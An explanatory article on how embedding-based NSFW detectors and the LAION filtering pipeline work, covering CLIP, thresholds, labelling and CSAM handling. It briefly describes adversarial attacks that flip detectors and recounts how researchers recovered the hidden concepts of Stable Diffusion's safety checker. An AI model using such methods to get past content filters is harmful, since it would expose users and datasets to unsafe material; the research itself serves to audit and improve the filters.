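# Detecting and Filtering NSFW Images by Embedding Similarity, and Why Adversarial Attacks Can Defeat It

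## What is filtered, and how images are compared as vectors

NSFW detection is the automatic recognition of images that are "not safe for work", mainly those showing nudity or sexual content, though some systems also cover violence or gore. Websites use it to moderate uploads, companies that run image generators use it to check outputs, and AI developers use it to filter the images they train their models on. Many of the detectors that need the least computation first use a neural network, the encoder, to turn the image into a vector of several hundred numbers, the embedding. They then classify the image from the embedding alone, either by passing it to a small classifier or by measuring how close it is to the embeddings of known NSFW images. This method is fast enough for billions of images and fairly accurate on ordinary ones, but it is vulnerable to adversarial attacks. An attacker can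 alter the pixels by amounts a viewer barely notices and shift the embedding far enough to reverse the detector's decision.

### Why the collections are so large

Computer vision long relied on photographs that people had labelled by hand. Such labels are good but slow to produce. MS-COCO, a standard hand-labelled set, has about 330,000 image-text pairs, and Visual Genome has about 5 million. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, instead gathered 400 million images from the web along with the text that already accompanied them. They used these pairs to train a model called CLIP, and much of the later work on filtering builds on it. Web text needs no annotators and isn't limited to categories that a dataset's designers chose in advance.

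OpenAI released its CLIP model but not the image-text pairs used to train it. In response, the non-profit LAION built an open dataset of 5.85 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022, *LAION-5B*). The text is mostly alt-text, the description a page carries for readers who cannot see the image. Later datasets were larger. The pool behind DataComp, a benchmark for data filtering, has 12.8 billion pairs according to *DanQing* (2026), and Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues built a set of 100 billion at Google DeepMind (2025, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*).

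Datasets have grown because, empirically, a model's error often follows a power law, $f(x) = \alpha x^{-c} + \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the amount of data and $\varepsilon$ is a floor that more data does not lower. Each tenfold increase therefore helps, but by less than the one before. Wang and colleagues found that going from 10 to 100 billion pairs brought no significant gain on the usual, mostly Western benchmarks, but still helped on rarer material. For one model, accuracy at placing household photographs by region rose from 35.9% to 41.7% with the same amount of computing. Developers therefore still have a reason to collect everything, and even a selective dataset starts from a huge pool. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) began with 2.9 billion pairs and kept 103.8 million.

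A pool of 5.85 billion images is too large for a person to look through. Someone who judged one image per second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 800 years. Using a large vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a question and answers in text, was not much more practical when *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) measured it. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model of the time, took about 50 minutes and $20 for 1,000 images. At that price, checking the whole pool once would have cost $117 million.

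### Legal NSFW content, other harmful images and CSAM

A web crawl collects several kinds of unwanted images, which call for different treatment. Most NSFW images show adults and are legal. Whether to keep them depends on the purpose of the dataset, so Schuhmann and colleagues tagged them and left the choice to the user. They gave a separate tag to images that are inappropriate in other ways, such as scenes of harm or degradation. Qu and colleagues used a longer list, the 11 categories in OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E. These include hate, self-harm, violence, deception and spam as well as sexual content, so a nudity detector covers very little of the list.

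US federal law prohibits possessing as well as distributing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including computer-generated images indistinguishable from a real minor, according to the Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Child Pornography*. Developers therefore cannot train a detector in the ordinary way, by collecting and labelling examples. The main tool is hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal images, so that nobody has to view the file. It finds only images already on the list of known material. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) supplemented it with classifiers and searches for similar embeddings, and outside parties verified the new candidates.

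A collection of supposedly legal NSFW images needs this check too. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that NudeNet, a dataset researchers had used to develop nudity detectors, contained such material. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, the dataset held more than 700,000 images scraped from the internet, more than 120 of which showed identified or known victims, and over 250 academic works had cited or used it. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) ran every dataset through hashing and classification software from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, before using adult images in their experiments. A single "unsafe" score cannot express some platforms' rules because, as they point out, a platform may reasonably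 tolerate some adult content while allowing nothing that involves minors.

### "Unsafe" as a matter of policy

For legal content there is often no fact that would settle whether an image is unsafe. Qu and colleagues labelled 12,932 images themselves. Two annotators read the same written definitions and independently marked each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable (too blurred to judge, for example). Where they differed, a third annotator gave another label and the majority decided. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

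$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone always agrees. The result was 0.47, which counts as moderate. Some of the disagreement may concern the "not applicable" label, which 2,786 images ended up with. Even so, these were three co-authors of one paper with one set of definitions, and a wider public would hardly agree more.

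*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) recruited 637 raters, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. Inter-rater reliability was only 0.24. This understates agreement on ordinary images, because the study deliberately used cases on which trained policy raters were split. Differences between groups were real but small. A woman's rating of harm to herself was higher than a man's with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups, 0.57 on the same scale, was between Black and White raters. Much of the disagreement seems to be between individuals rather than between groups.

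The same difficulty arises outside sex and violence. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the project's own announcement, describes a failed attempt to build a test set for a watermark detector. People could not agree on whether small transparent text at the bottom of a picture was a watermark. An NSFW detector's accuracy figure therefore measures agreement with one group's labels under one policy, and some of the "errors" will be images that reasonable people would label differently.

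### How CLIP learns to compare images and text

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford and colleagues trained them together to match each image in a batch with its caption. They had first tried predicting the caption's exact words, but that was much harder because people can describe the same picture in many ways. Switching to matching made training about four times more efficient.

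1. Take a batch of $N$ image-text pairs. Radford and colleagues used $N = 32{,}768$.
2. Pass each image through the image encoder and each text through the text encoder. Project both results into a space with the same number of dimensions, and scale every vector to length 1.
3. Compute the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$. This gives an $N \times N$ table of about 1.07 billion numbers, of which only the $N$ on the diagonal belong to real pairs.
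4. For each image, turn its row of similarities into probabilities over the texts and penalise the model when the right text gets a low one. The loss is

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}.$$

5. Do the same for each text over all the images, and average the two losses.
6. Adjust both encoders slightly so that the loss falls, which pulls real pairs together and pushes the $N^2 - N$ wrong ones apart. Then take the next batch.

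The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the model's probabilities. At its starting value of 0.07, a text whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's is about four times as probable. Training adjusts $\tau$ along with the model's other parameters.

No one labels the training images as safe or unsafe for the model. If the embedding captures nudity, that is because captions and alt-texts of nude images differ from those of other images, and an encoder that registers the difference matches more images to their text correctly. The same holds for thousands of other properties, which is why one encoder can serve so many purposes.

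### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, write the image encoder as a function $\phi$ that maps an image to a vector of $D$ real numbers. That vector, $\phi(x)$, is the embedding of image $x$. In the larger CLIP model that LAION used, $D$ is 768. The individual numbers have no ready meaning; what carries information is the direction of the vector compared with the directions of others. The usual measure of likeness is therefore the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

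$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}.$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose that embeddings had only three dimensions, and that a known NSFW image has the embedding $r = (2, 1, 2)$. Two new images arrive, with embeddings $a = (4, 4, 2)$ and $b = (2, -2, 1)$. The lengths of $r$, $a$ and $b$ are 3, 6 and 3. Then

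$$\cos(r,a) = \frac{8 + 4 + 4}{3 \cdot 6} \approx 0.89, \qquad \cos(r,b) = \frac{4 - 2 + 2}{3 \cdot 3} \approx 0.44.$$

The first image's vector $a$ is at an angle of about 27 degrees to the known image's vector $r$, and the second image's vector $b$ is at about 64 degrees, so a filter that flags cosine similarities above 0.8 blocks only the first image. Straight-line distance would rank the second image as closer, since $b$ is 3.2 units from $r$ and $a$ is 3.6. The rankings differ because cosine similarity ignores the vectors' lengths. When all vectors have length 1, as in CLIP's training, the two measures give the same ranking.

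The meaning of a cosine value depends on the encoder and the kind of comparison. LAION kept an English caption if its similarity to the image was at least 0.28. Aubin and colleagues compared images with other images, using an encoder built to find copies, and treated pairs above 0.75 as near-duplicates.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Every detector of this type ends in a number, whether a similarity or a classifier's score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags an image. A false negative is an unsafe image that passes. A false positive is a safe image that the detector flags. Ten invented images, four of them unsafe, show how the two depend on each other:

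| Score | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

| Threshold | Flagged | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
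| 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe images that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and is high only if both are. Qu and colleagues chose it for their tests because it accounts for both false positives and missed unsafe images. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which users rarely do. LAION set its threshold at 0.5, and Beaumont notes that others may prefer a different balance. Aubin and colleagues ran several classifiers and removed an image if any one of them flagged it, knowingly losing some safe images to catch more unsafe ones. According to NewsX's *How Did Amazon Detect So Much Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Amazon also over-reports when it scans training data for known CSAM so as not to miss anything, and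 accepts that many reports may be false positives.

The share of unsafe images in a dataset also affects how many of the removed images are safe. LAION's detector flagged about 3% of its dataset. If 3% of a million images are NSFW, a detector that misclassifies 4% of both safe and unsafe images will catch 28,800 of the 30,000 NSFW images. It will also flag 38,800 safe images, so more than half of the images it removes will be safe, even though it classifies 96% of all images correctly.

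### Why filters work on embeddings

The main advantage of filtering by embedding similarity is that it adds little computation, because dataset builders usually need the embeddings anyway to check that captions fit their images, find duplicates or make the collection searchable. Beaumont reports that computing them for LAION-5B with the larger CLIP model took a week on 32 A100 graphics processors, each processing 312 images per second. The embeddings filled 9 terabytes, or about 1,500 bytes per image. LAION then used them for its search index, watermark tags and NSFW tags. Comparing a stored embedding with one reference vector takes 768 multiplications, while encoding the image again takes billions.

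Aubin and colleagues continue this practice by including three precomputed embeddings per image in their dataset, so that later users don't have to process the pixels again. Anyone who wants a stricter safety filter can run one on those embeddings. Such a filter can use only the information the encoder kept, so it classifies two images with the same embedding the same way, however different they look.

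## Turning an embedding into a safe or unsafe verdict

Developers have built detectors that turn an embedding into a verdict in four ways: measuring its similarity to fixed concepts, comparing it with two learned prompts, passing it through a small trained network, or copying the label of the most similar known image. All of them first shrink the image, usually to 224 by 224 pixels, rescale the pixel values to resemble those of CLIP's training images, and run the image encoder. Most use ViT-L/14, the larger CLIP model, which produces an embedding of 768 numbers.

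### Similarity to fixed concepts

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022, came with a safety checker that examines each generated image before the user sees it. The checker's developers published its code but no documentation, so *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs how it works from the code. The checker uses only the finished image, not the user's prompt. It stores 17 vectors, which are the CLIP text embeddings of words or short phrases for unsafe things, and computes the cosine similarity between the image's CLIP embedding and each vector. CLIP's training pulls the embeddings of images towards those of their captions, so an image that shows nudity should lie fairly close to the text embeddings of words for nudity.

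Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold. Three further "special care" concepts never block an image by themselves. If the image is close to one of them, the checker becomes slightly stricter about the other 17. In the source code, Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py* (2023), the rule amounts to this:

```
e = CLIP embedding of the image
extra = 0
for each of the 3 special-care concepts s:
    if cos(e, s) > threshold(s):  extra = 0.01
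for each of the 17 unsafe concepts c:
    if cos(e, c) + extra > threshold(c):  flag the image
```

A single match flags the image, and the checker replaces it with a black one. According to a comment in the code, operators can start the adjustment above zero. This makes the filter stricter for all 17 concepts and blocks more harmless images. An appendix by Rando and colleagues swaps the adjustment's two values, but their main text agrees with the code.

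The 17 thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22, which correspond to angles of about 77 to 80 degrees. They are much lower than the 0.8 in the earlier example because that example compared images with images. In CLIP, even an image and a text that fit each other well have a low cosine similarity, and LAION accepted a caption as a match from 0.28. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine still closer to zero, typically about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$ in either direction. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a similarity of 0.19 can be more than chance. The special-care adjustment of 0.01 changes the angle by only about 0.6 of a degree.

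The developers released the concepts only as vectors, and later explained that they wanted to spare users the explicit words. But the concepts were easy to recover. Anyone with the same encoder can embed a long list of candidate words and look for a cosine similarity of 1, much as one recovers a weak password from its hash. Rando and colleagues did this in about a minute on one graphics processor and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. A list that LAION had posted elsewhere, without saying what it was for, later confirmed the result. All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts refer to children. None covers violence, so the checker ignores gore by design. Developers who built products on the checker could not see this by looking at the unlabelled vectors.

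This design needs no labelled images. To cover a new subject, someone writes a phrase, embeds it and picks a threshold. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, compared three widely used detectors, and this was the only one with no training of its own. They note that LAION used a similar method to filter LAION-400M, its earlier dataset of 400 million pairs. The drawback is that the results depend on the choice of words and on thresholds set by hand, and a word that seems apt to a person may not have the most useful embedding.

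### Two learned prompts

*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) describes Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images in general that uses vectors fitted to examples instead of hand-picked words. It is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety.

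Q16 begins with two ordinary sentences, which state that the image is about something positive or about something negative. CLIP's text encoder turns them into two embeddings, $z_+$ and $z_-$. From then on the words no longer matter. Training leaves both encoders as they are and adjusts only the numbers in the two vectors, by gradient descent, until labelled images lie closer to the right one. For an image $x$ with embedding $\phi(x)$, the score for "inappropriate" is

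$$p_-(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x), z_-)\big)}{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x), z_-)\big) + \exp\big(\cos(\phi(x), z_+)\big)},$$

and the output is whichever of the two labels has the higher score. The finished vectors needn't correspond to any sentence that a person could write.

No one has to choose a similarity threshold here, because the two vectors compete with each other. If $\hat z_-$ and $\hat z_+$ are the same vectors scaled to length 1, the image counts as inappropriate exactly when

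$$\phi(x) \cdot (\hat z_- - \hat z_+) > 0.$$

The two prompts thus reduce to a single direction, and the boundary between the classes is a plane through the origin. In Stable Diffusion's checker, each concept instead defines a wide cone of directions, and the checker flags an image as unsafe if its embedding falls inside at least one cone.

The labelled images came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. Schramowski and colleagues treated the 962 images with a mean rating below 2.5 as inappropriate, used the 712 with a mean above 3.5 as counterexamples, and left out the rest. The original handwritten sentences performed about as well as a classifier trained on the features of a standard image-recognition network, though they were weak on one of the two classes. Tuning on only 60 images raised accuracy above 90%.

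The tuning needs only a few examples because CLIP's embedding already separates such images fairly well, so it mainly has to find the right direction. A comparison of networks with the same architecture supports this. The one pretrained on web images and their captions reached 90.6% on the database, while those pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs reached at most 85.0%, even after the whole network was retrained.

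The two vectors encode the average moral judgement of one group of raters, on clear cases only. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against deleting images based on Q16's output alone. They intended it to select images for a person to review and describe. When they applied it to ImageNet, they fitted the prompts to more extreme examples, with ratings below 1.5, and it still selected about 40,000 images.

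### A trained classifier head

LAION's own detector, which produced the NSFW tags for LAION-5B, puts a small neural network on top of the embedding. Schuhmann (2022), who led the LAION-5B project, describes it as a lightweight model that takes a ViT-L/14 embedding and estimates a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means NSFW. LAION publishes this value as p_unsafe. The exact layers appear in NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, the documentation of a toolkit for preparing training data that includes a copy of the detector:

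1. Standardise the embedding. The first layer subtracts a stored mean from each of the 768 numbers and divides by a stored standard deviation. This differs from scaling the vector to length 1, since it treats every number separately.
2. Compute 64 weighted sums of the result and set the negative ones to zero.
3. Do the same with 512 sums of those 64 numbers, and then with 256 sums of those 512.
4. Compute one last weighted sum, $t$, and squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

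$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-t)}.$$

Setting negative values to zero in steps 2 and 3 lets the network draw a bent boundary. Without it, the layers together would amount to one weighted sum and the boundary would be flat, as in Q16. The odd sequence of widths probably comes from LAION's use of AutoKeras, software that searches for a network layout automatically. The head has about 214,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 428 million in a complete CLIP model of this type, with both encoders.

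The training set contained about 240,000 images, chosen from a larger set of 682,550 that Schuhmann and colleagues describe. Leu and colleagues point out that LAION never specified how it chose the smaller set for the head. To build the larger set, Schuhmann and colleagues searched LAION-400M for images whose CLIP embeddings lay close to those of keywords for five categories: neutral images, drawings, pornography, sexually explicit anime-style drawings, and suggestive pictures. They labeled each image with the category whose keywords had retrieved it, then added safe and explicit drawings from two art collections. Schuhmann warns that the training data are "not fully manually annotated" and therefore unsuitable as a test.

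This labelling is somewhat circular, because CLIP similarity supplied many of the labels that the head then learned to predict from CLIP embeddings. If CLIP places a harmless kind of picture near a sexual keyword, the mistake can enter the training data as a correct answer. The process is not entirely circular, because the 3,000 test images were labelled by hand, and the head's output matched 96.1% of those labels, according to Beaumont's announcement of the dataset. Still, what the head learned to classify as unsafe depends largely on a few keywords and how CLIP encodes them.

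The verdict also depends on how a detector reduces its categories to safe and unsafe. When LAION used the five categories for a binary classifier, it counted suggestive pictures as NSFW and all non-explicit drawings as safe. Another detector in the audit by Leu and colleagues uses the same five categories but flags an image only if its pornography score exceeds 0.7. The two detectors would disagree on many swimwear photographs even if both put them in the right category.

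LAION calls p_unsafe a probability, but it can be one only when the mix of images is similar to the training mix. In the set of 682,550 images, 40% belonged to the three categories that LAION counted as NSFW, while the detector flags about 3% of LAION-5B. Suppose a head was trained on a mix that was 40% NSFW and was perfectly calibrated on it. If only 3% of web images are NSFW, a web image with a score of 0.5 would have about a 4% chance of being unsafe. The head's actual training mix may have been different, but the score is still better read as a ranking than as a probability.

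Users have therefore chosen very different thresholds. LAION used 0.5 for its published statistics, and Leu and colleagues used 0.7, so an image scoring 0.6 would count as NSFW only under the first. In the revised dataset Re-LAION-5B, LAION (2024) used 0.45 for a version without most NSFW images. For a more permissive version it used 0.95, and removed an image above that value only if its text also looked suspicious. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a paper on making fast image generators safer, kept only images below 0.2. More than 90% of the LAION subset it started from still passed this strict threshold.

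Developers can add a head for each category they want to detect. Qu and colleagues tested MultiHeaded, a detector with five heads on one CLIP encoder, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. It was trained on only 800 AI-generated images. Qu and colleagues also trained 11 heads of their own, one for each category in their taxonomy. Each head learned to classify images from the other ten categories as safe, so that it would flag only its own.

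### The nearest labelled image

The fourth design has no training stage at all. It keeps a pool of reference images with known labels and gives a new image the label of the one it most resembles. If the pool contains images $r_1, \dots, r_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the verdict is

$$\hat y(x) = y_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_{i}\ \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(r_i)\big).$$

Croce and colleagues built such a detector with 1,500 reference images, 500 from each of three classes: neutral, pornographic and suggestive. They treated the suggestive class as a buffer, so images assigned to it count as uncertain. To compare their detector directly with LAION's, which has no such class, they dropped the buffer and used the remaining 1,000 images. Although that is less than 1% of the number LAION used for training, the simple method came close to LAION's detector on unsafe images.

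The pool of reference images is easy to change. If the detector keeps flagging medical photographs, its operator can add a few with the label "safe", and the change takes effect at once. The operator can also look up which reference image decided a case, but can learn very little from a head's 214,000 numbers. However, a single mislabelled reference image determines the verdict for every image closest to it. Detectors commonly reduce this problem by taking a vote among several neighbours, though Croce and colleagues used only one.

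Another problem is that the formula labels every image, even one unlike anything in the pool. An X-ray or a page of text gets the class of the most similar reference, even when that similarity is low. Stable Diffusion's checker instead passes any image that is far from all 17 concepts.

### One embedding, different verdicts

The designs can give different verdicts on the same image. Suppose, for example, that an image's embedding is $q = (2, 3, 6)$, which has length 7.

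For the fixed-concept design, take a single unsafe concept with the text embedding $c = (6, 3, -2)$, also of length 7, and a threshold of 0.19. Then

$$\cos(q, c) = \frac{12 + 9 - 12}{7 \cdot 7} = \frac{9}{49} \approx 0.184.$$

This is just below the threshold, so the image passes. If the image had been near a special-care concept, the checker would have added 0.01, bringing the total to 0.194, and blocked it.

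For the trained head, first scale $q$ to length 1, which gives about $(0.29, 0.43, 0.86)$. Let the stored means be $(0.19, 0.63, 0.46)$ and the stored standard deviations $(0.1, 0.2, 0.2)$. The standardised embedding is then $(1, -1, 2)$. A toy head with one layer of two units might compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 1 - (-1)) = 2, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ -1 - 2) = 0,$$

and then $t = h_1 - h_2 - 1 = 1$. The score is $1/(1 + \exp(-1)) \approx 0.73$, and at a threshold of 0.5 the image is unsafe.

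For the nearest-image design, suppose the pool holds one image of each class, all with embeddings of length 7: a suggestive one at $(3, 2, 6)$, a safe one at $(2, 6, 3)$ and an unsafe one at $(6, 2, 3)$. Their similarities to $q$ are $48/49$, $40/49$ and $36/49$. The suggestive image is nearest, so the verdict is "uncertain". Without the buffer class, the safe image would be nearest and the verdict would be "safe".

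| Design | Result for $q$ | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed concepts | similarity 0.184, threshold 0.19 | safe | a special-care concept nearby |
| Trained head | score 0.73, threshold 0.5 | unsafe | a threshold of 0.95 |
| Nearest labelled image | 0.98 suggestive, 0.82 safe, 0.73 unsafe | uncertain | dropping the buffer class |

The three methods can disagree without any arithmetical error because they use the same information differently. The first measures closeness to a word, the second applies a boundary learned from many labels, and the third relies on one example. They are most likely to disagree on borderline images, which people also disagree about.

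### Detectors that start from pixels

NudeNet, a popular open-source nudity detector, comes in two versions, neither of which uses CLIP. Studies that report results "with NudeNet" may have used either. Qu and colleagues tested the classifier, which labels the whole image as explicit or not explicit. It is a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across the pixels, and its developers trained it on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images. The other version is a detector that draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a label and a confidence score. *Haste Makes Waste?* used the detector with its default confidence threshold of 0.2 and counted an image as unsafe if it had at least one box from any of five classes of exposed body parts.

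Unlike a single score, the boxes show a moderator what triggered the verdict and let a platform set its policy by body part. They may also help when the explicit part of an image is small. An embedding summarises the whole picture, and Rando and colleagues found that many harmless details can pull it away from the concept a checker looks for. They suggested dividing an image into parts and checking each one, which is close to what a box detector does. But NudeNet covers only nudity, and it has to process the pixels of every image even when the embeddings already exist.

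A classifier that works from pixels can be much smaller than one that works from embeddings. The pixel-based network that Leu and colleagues audited takes up 85 megabytes, while CLIP with LAION's head takes up 888, of which the head accounts for less than one megabyte. For a website that checks single uploads and has no other use for embeddings, the pixel network may well require fewer computing resources. LAION also started with a pixel classifier before moving to the CLIP head.

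### Asking a vision-language model

Qu and colleagues built three safety classifiers from VLMs (GPT-4V and the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP) and gave each one three prompts. The first asked whether the image was safe or unsafe and left the meaning of "unsafe" to the model. The second added the definition of an unsafe category. The third also told the model to set aside its own definition, in case its earlier safety training still influenced the answer. Because the models often replied in long sentences, a smaller language model sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain.

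Because the policy is text, a platform can rewrite it without training anything. A model may still judge images by what it learned earlier rather than by the text, so Qu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA to follow the policy. They paired each unsafe training image with two policies. The correct answer was "unsafe" for the policy that included the category the image violated, among others, and "safe" for the one that listed only categories it did not violate. Memorising which images were bad would not have worked, so the model had to compare each image with the policy. A fixed head or a pair of learned prompts can't adapt to a new policy in this way, because its policy is set during training.

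Some VLMs, such as LLaVA, read images through CLIP's image encoder, so they may share some of its weaknesses. But VLMs cover more kinds of harm than most of the older detectors, and GPT-4V performed best overall in Qu and colleagues' tests.

Their disadvantage is cost. Once the embedding exists, the four embedding-based designs need very little arithmetic:

| Design | What it needs in advance | Multiplications per image (768-number embeddings) |
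|---|---|---|
| Q16 | two vectors tuned on about 1,500 rated images | 1,536 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 20 text embeddings, each with a threshold | 15,360 |
| LAION's head | 214,000 numbers fitted to about 240,000 images | about 213,000 |
| Nearest labelled image | 1,500 labelled images | 1,152,000 |

Even the largest of these figures is tiny next to the billions of multiplications in the encoder, so in practice nearly all the computation behind a verdict goes into producing the embedding. The nearest-image method needs more comparisons as its pool grows, but an approximate search index can avoid most of them. The head is light enough to run on the same graphics processor while the encoder is working, according to NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, a guide to the toolkit's copy of the detector.

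GPT-4V took 50 minutes and $20 to check 1,000 images, but it is several generations old, so its price is a poor guide to what current models cost. The time matters less than the money, since a user can send many requests in parallel. To check all 5.85 billion images of LAION-5B for $100,000, a VLM would have to cost less than 2 cents per 1,000 images, about a thousandth of what GPT-4V cost. Checking only the 3% that LAION's detector flags would cut the bill by a factor of more than 30, to about $3.5 million at GPT-4V's price, but every unsafe image the detector missed would stay in the dataset.

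## Filtering a dataset of billions of images

Dataset builders use an NSFW detector as one step in a pipeline. They collect links from a web archive, download the images, compute embeddings, discard images that don't fit their captions and score the rest with the detector. Then they keep, tag or remove each image. This last decision can matter as much as the score. Investigators found links to known CSAM in LAION-5B. LAION's detector had given most of those images very high scores, but LAION had used the scores only to tag images.

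### From a web page to an image-text pair

LAION and DataComp both start from Common Crawl's metadata files, which list each archived page's links and image tags but not its full text. Schuhmann (2021) explains in the LAION-400M announcement, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, that reading only these files is much faster than parsing whole pages.

Suppose one of the pages has a photograph of bathers with the alt-text "summer at the lake". LAION's software extracts the link and the text as a candidate pair. It drops the pair if the text has fewer than five characters or the image file is smaller than 5 kilobytes, which removes many icons and buttons. It also drops the pair if the dataset already has the same link and text. The same photograph at another address counts as new, so many duplicates remain.

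For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues then downloaded the images with about 300 small cloud machines, each of which processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion images take four to six months, which roughly fits the collection period of September 2021 to January 2022. LAION publishes links, texts and scores but keeps no archive of the images, so each user has to download them again. Because links go dead over time, later users get a smaller dataset than earlier ones, and auditors cannot check every image a model was trained on.

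### The check that removes most of the images

The software then encodes the photograph and its alt-text with ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model, and computes their cosine similarity. LAION-400M kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.3, a threshold Schuhmann chose after people judged how well texts and images matched at different values. For LAION-5B, the minimum was 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for all others, which were encoded with a multilingual version of CLIP. This step removed about 90% of 50 billion images and left just under 6 billion.

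Knowing Machines, a research project that examined LAION-5B's scores, found that many of the remaining pairs scored just above the threshold, so a slightly higher minimum would have made the dataset much smaller. It found only 22,645 images in the whole dataset with scores above 0.5. The highest scores tend to go to images that contain the words of their own alt-text.

The check measures only whether a text fits an image, so it doesn't work as a safety filter. It lets through a pornographic picture with an accurate caption and probably rejects a harmless holiday photograph labelled "IMG_2041".

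### LAION-400M's rule for dropping images

LAION-400M's NSFW filter used fixed concepts, much like Stable Diffusion's safety checker, but compared the concepts with each other instead of giving each one a threshold. Schuhmann describes these steps:

1. Compute the similarity between the image's embedding and the text embeddings of a list of categories. Most are harmless, such as "landscape", and some are sexual.
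2. Take the two most similar categories. If both are sexual, tag the image "NSFW". If one is, tag it "UNSURE". Otherwise tag it "UNLIKELY".
3. Drop an image tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE" if its text contains any word from a list related to minors.
4. Compare the image's embedding with categories related to minors, and drop the image if one of these is among its two closest.
5. Repeat the text check with words for animals.

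Schuhmann's description doesn't make clear whether step 4 covered every image. It presumably covered only those with one of the first two tags, since LAION's datasets still contain ordinary pictures of children. The rule was meant to remove only illegal material, so an image that passed all the steps stayed in the dataset even if its tag was "NSFW".

LAION checked the tags by hand on 3,456 samples:

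| | Tag: NSFW | Tag: not NSFW |
|---|---|---|
| Actually NSFW | 4 | 8 |
| Actually safe | 73 | 3,371 |

The tag was right for 97.7% of the samples, but it missed 8 of the 12 NSFW images, and 73 of the 77 images it flagged were safe. A filter that flagged nothing would have been right for 99.7%. Twelve NSFW images are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share that the tag catches could be from about 14% to 61%. Even so, the result doesn't support Schuhmann's description of the tagging as cautious, with few false negatives in exchange for more false positives. Schuhmann considered the errors unimportant because less than 1% of the images were NSFW. In a dataset of 413 million images, however, 8 misses per 3,456 samples would mean nearly a million untagged NSFW images.

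### LAION-5B's tags

For LAION-5B, LAION replaced the category comparison with the trained head that produces p_unsafe. The head uses embeddings from the larger ViT-L/14 model, which is nearly six times slower than ViT-B/32. LAION computed these embeddings after assembling the dataset, so it only had to encode images from the 5.85 billion pairs that had passed the similarity check. Encoding all 50 billion images would have taken about two months instead of a week.

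Schuhmann and colleagues added p_unsafe as a tag after selecting the images, so it played no part in deciding which ones entered the dataset. They used Q16 for the separate tag on other inappropriate images. They kept offensive but legal images to encourage research on dataset curation, and warned that removing every tagged image would not make the dataset truly safe. For illegal content, they report only that they used CLIP embeddings to filter it out. When the press later asked questions, LAION (2023) referred to the rule in Schuhmann's 2021 announcement for details.

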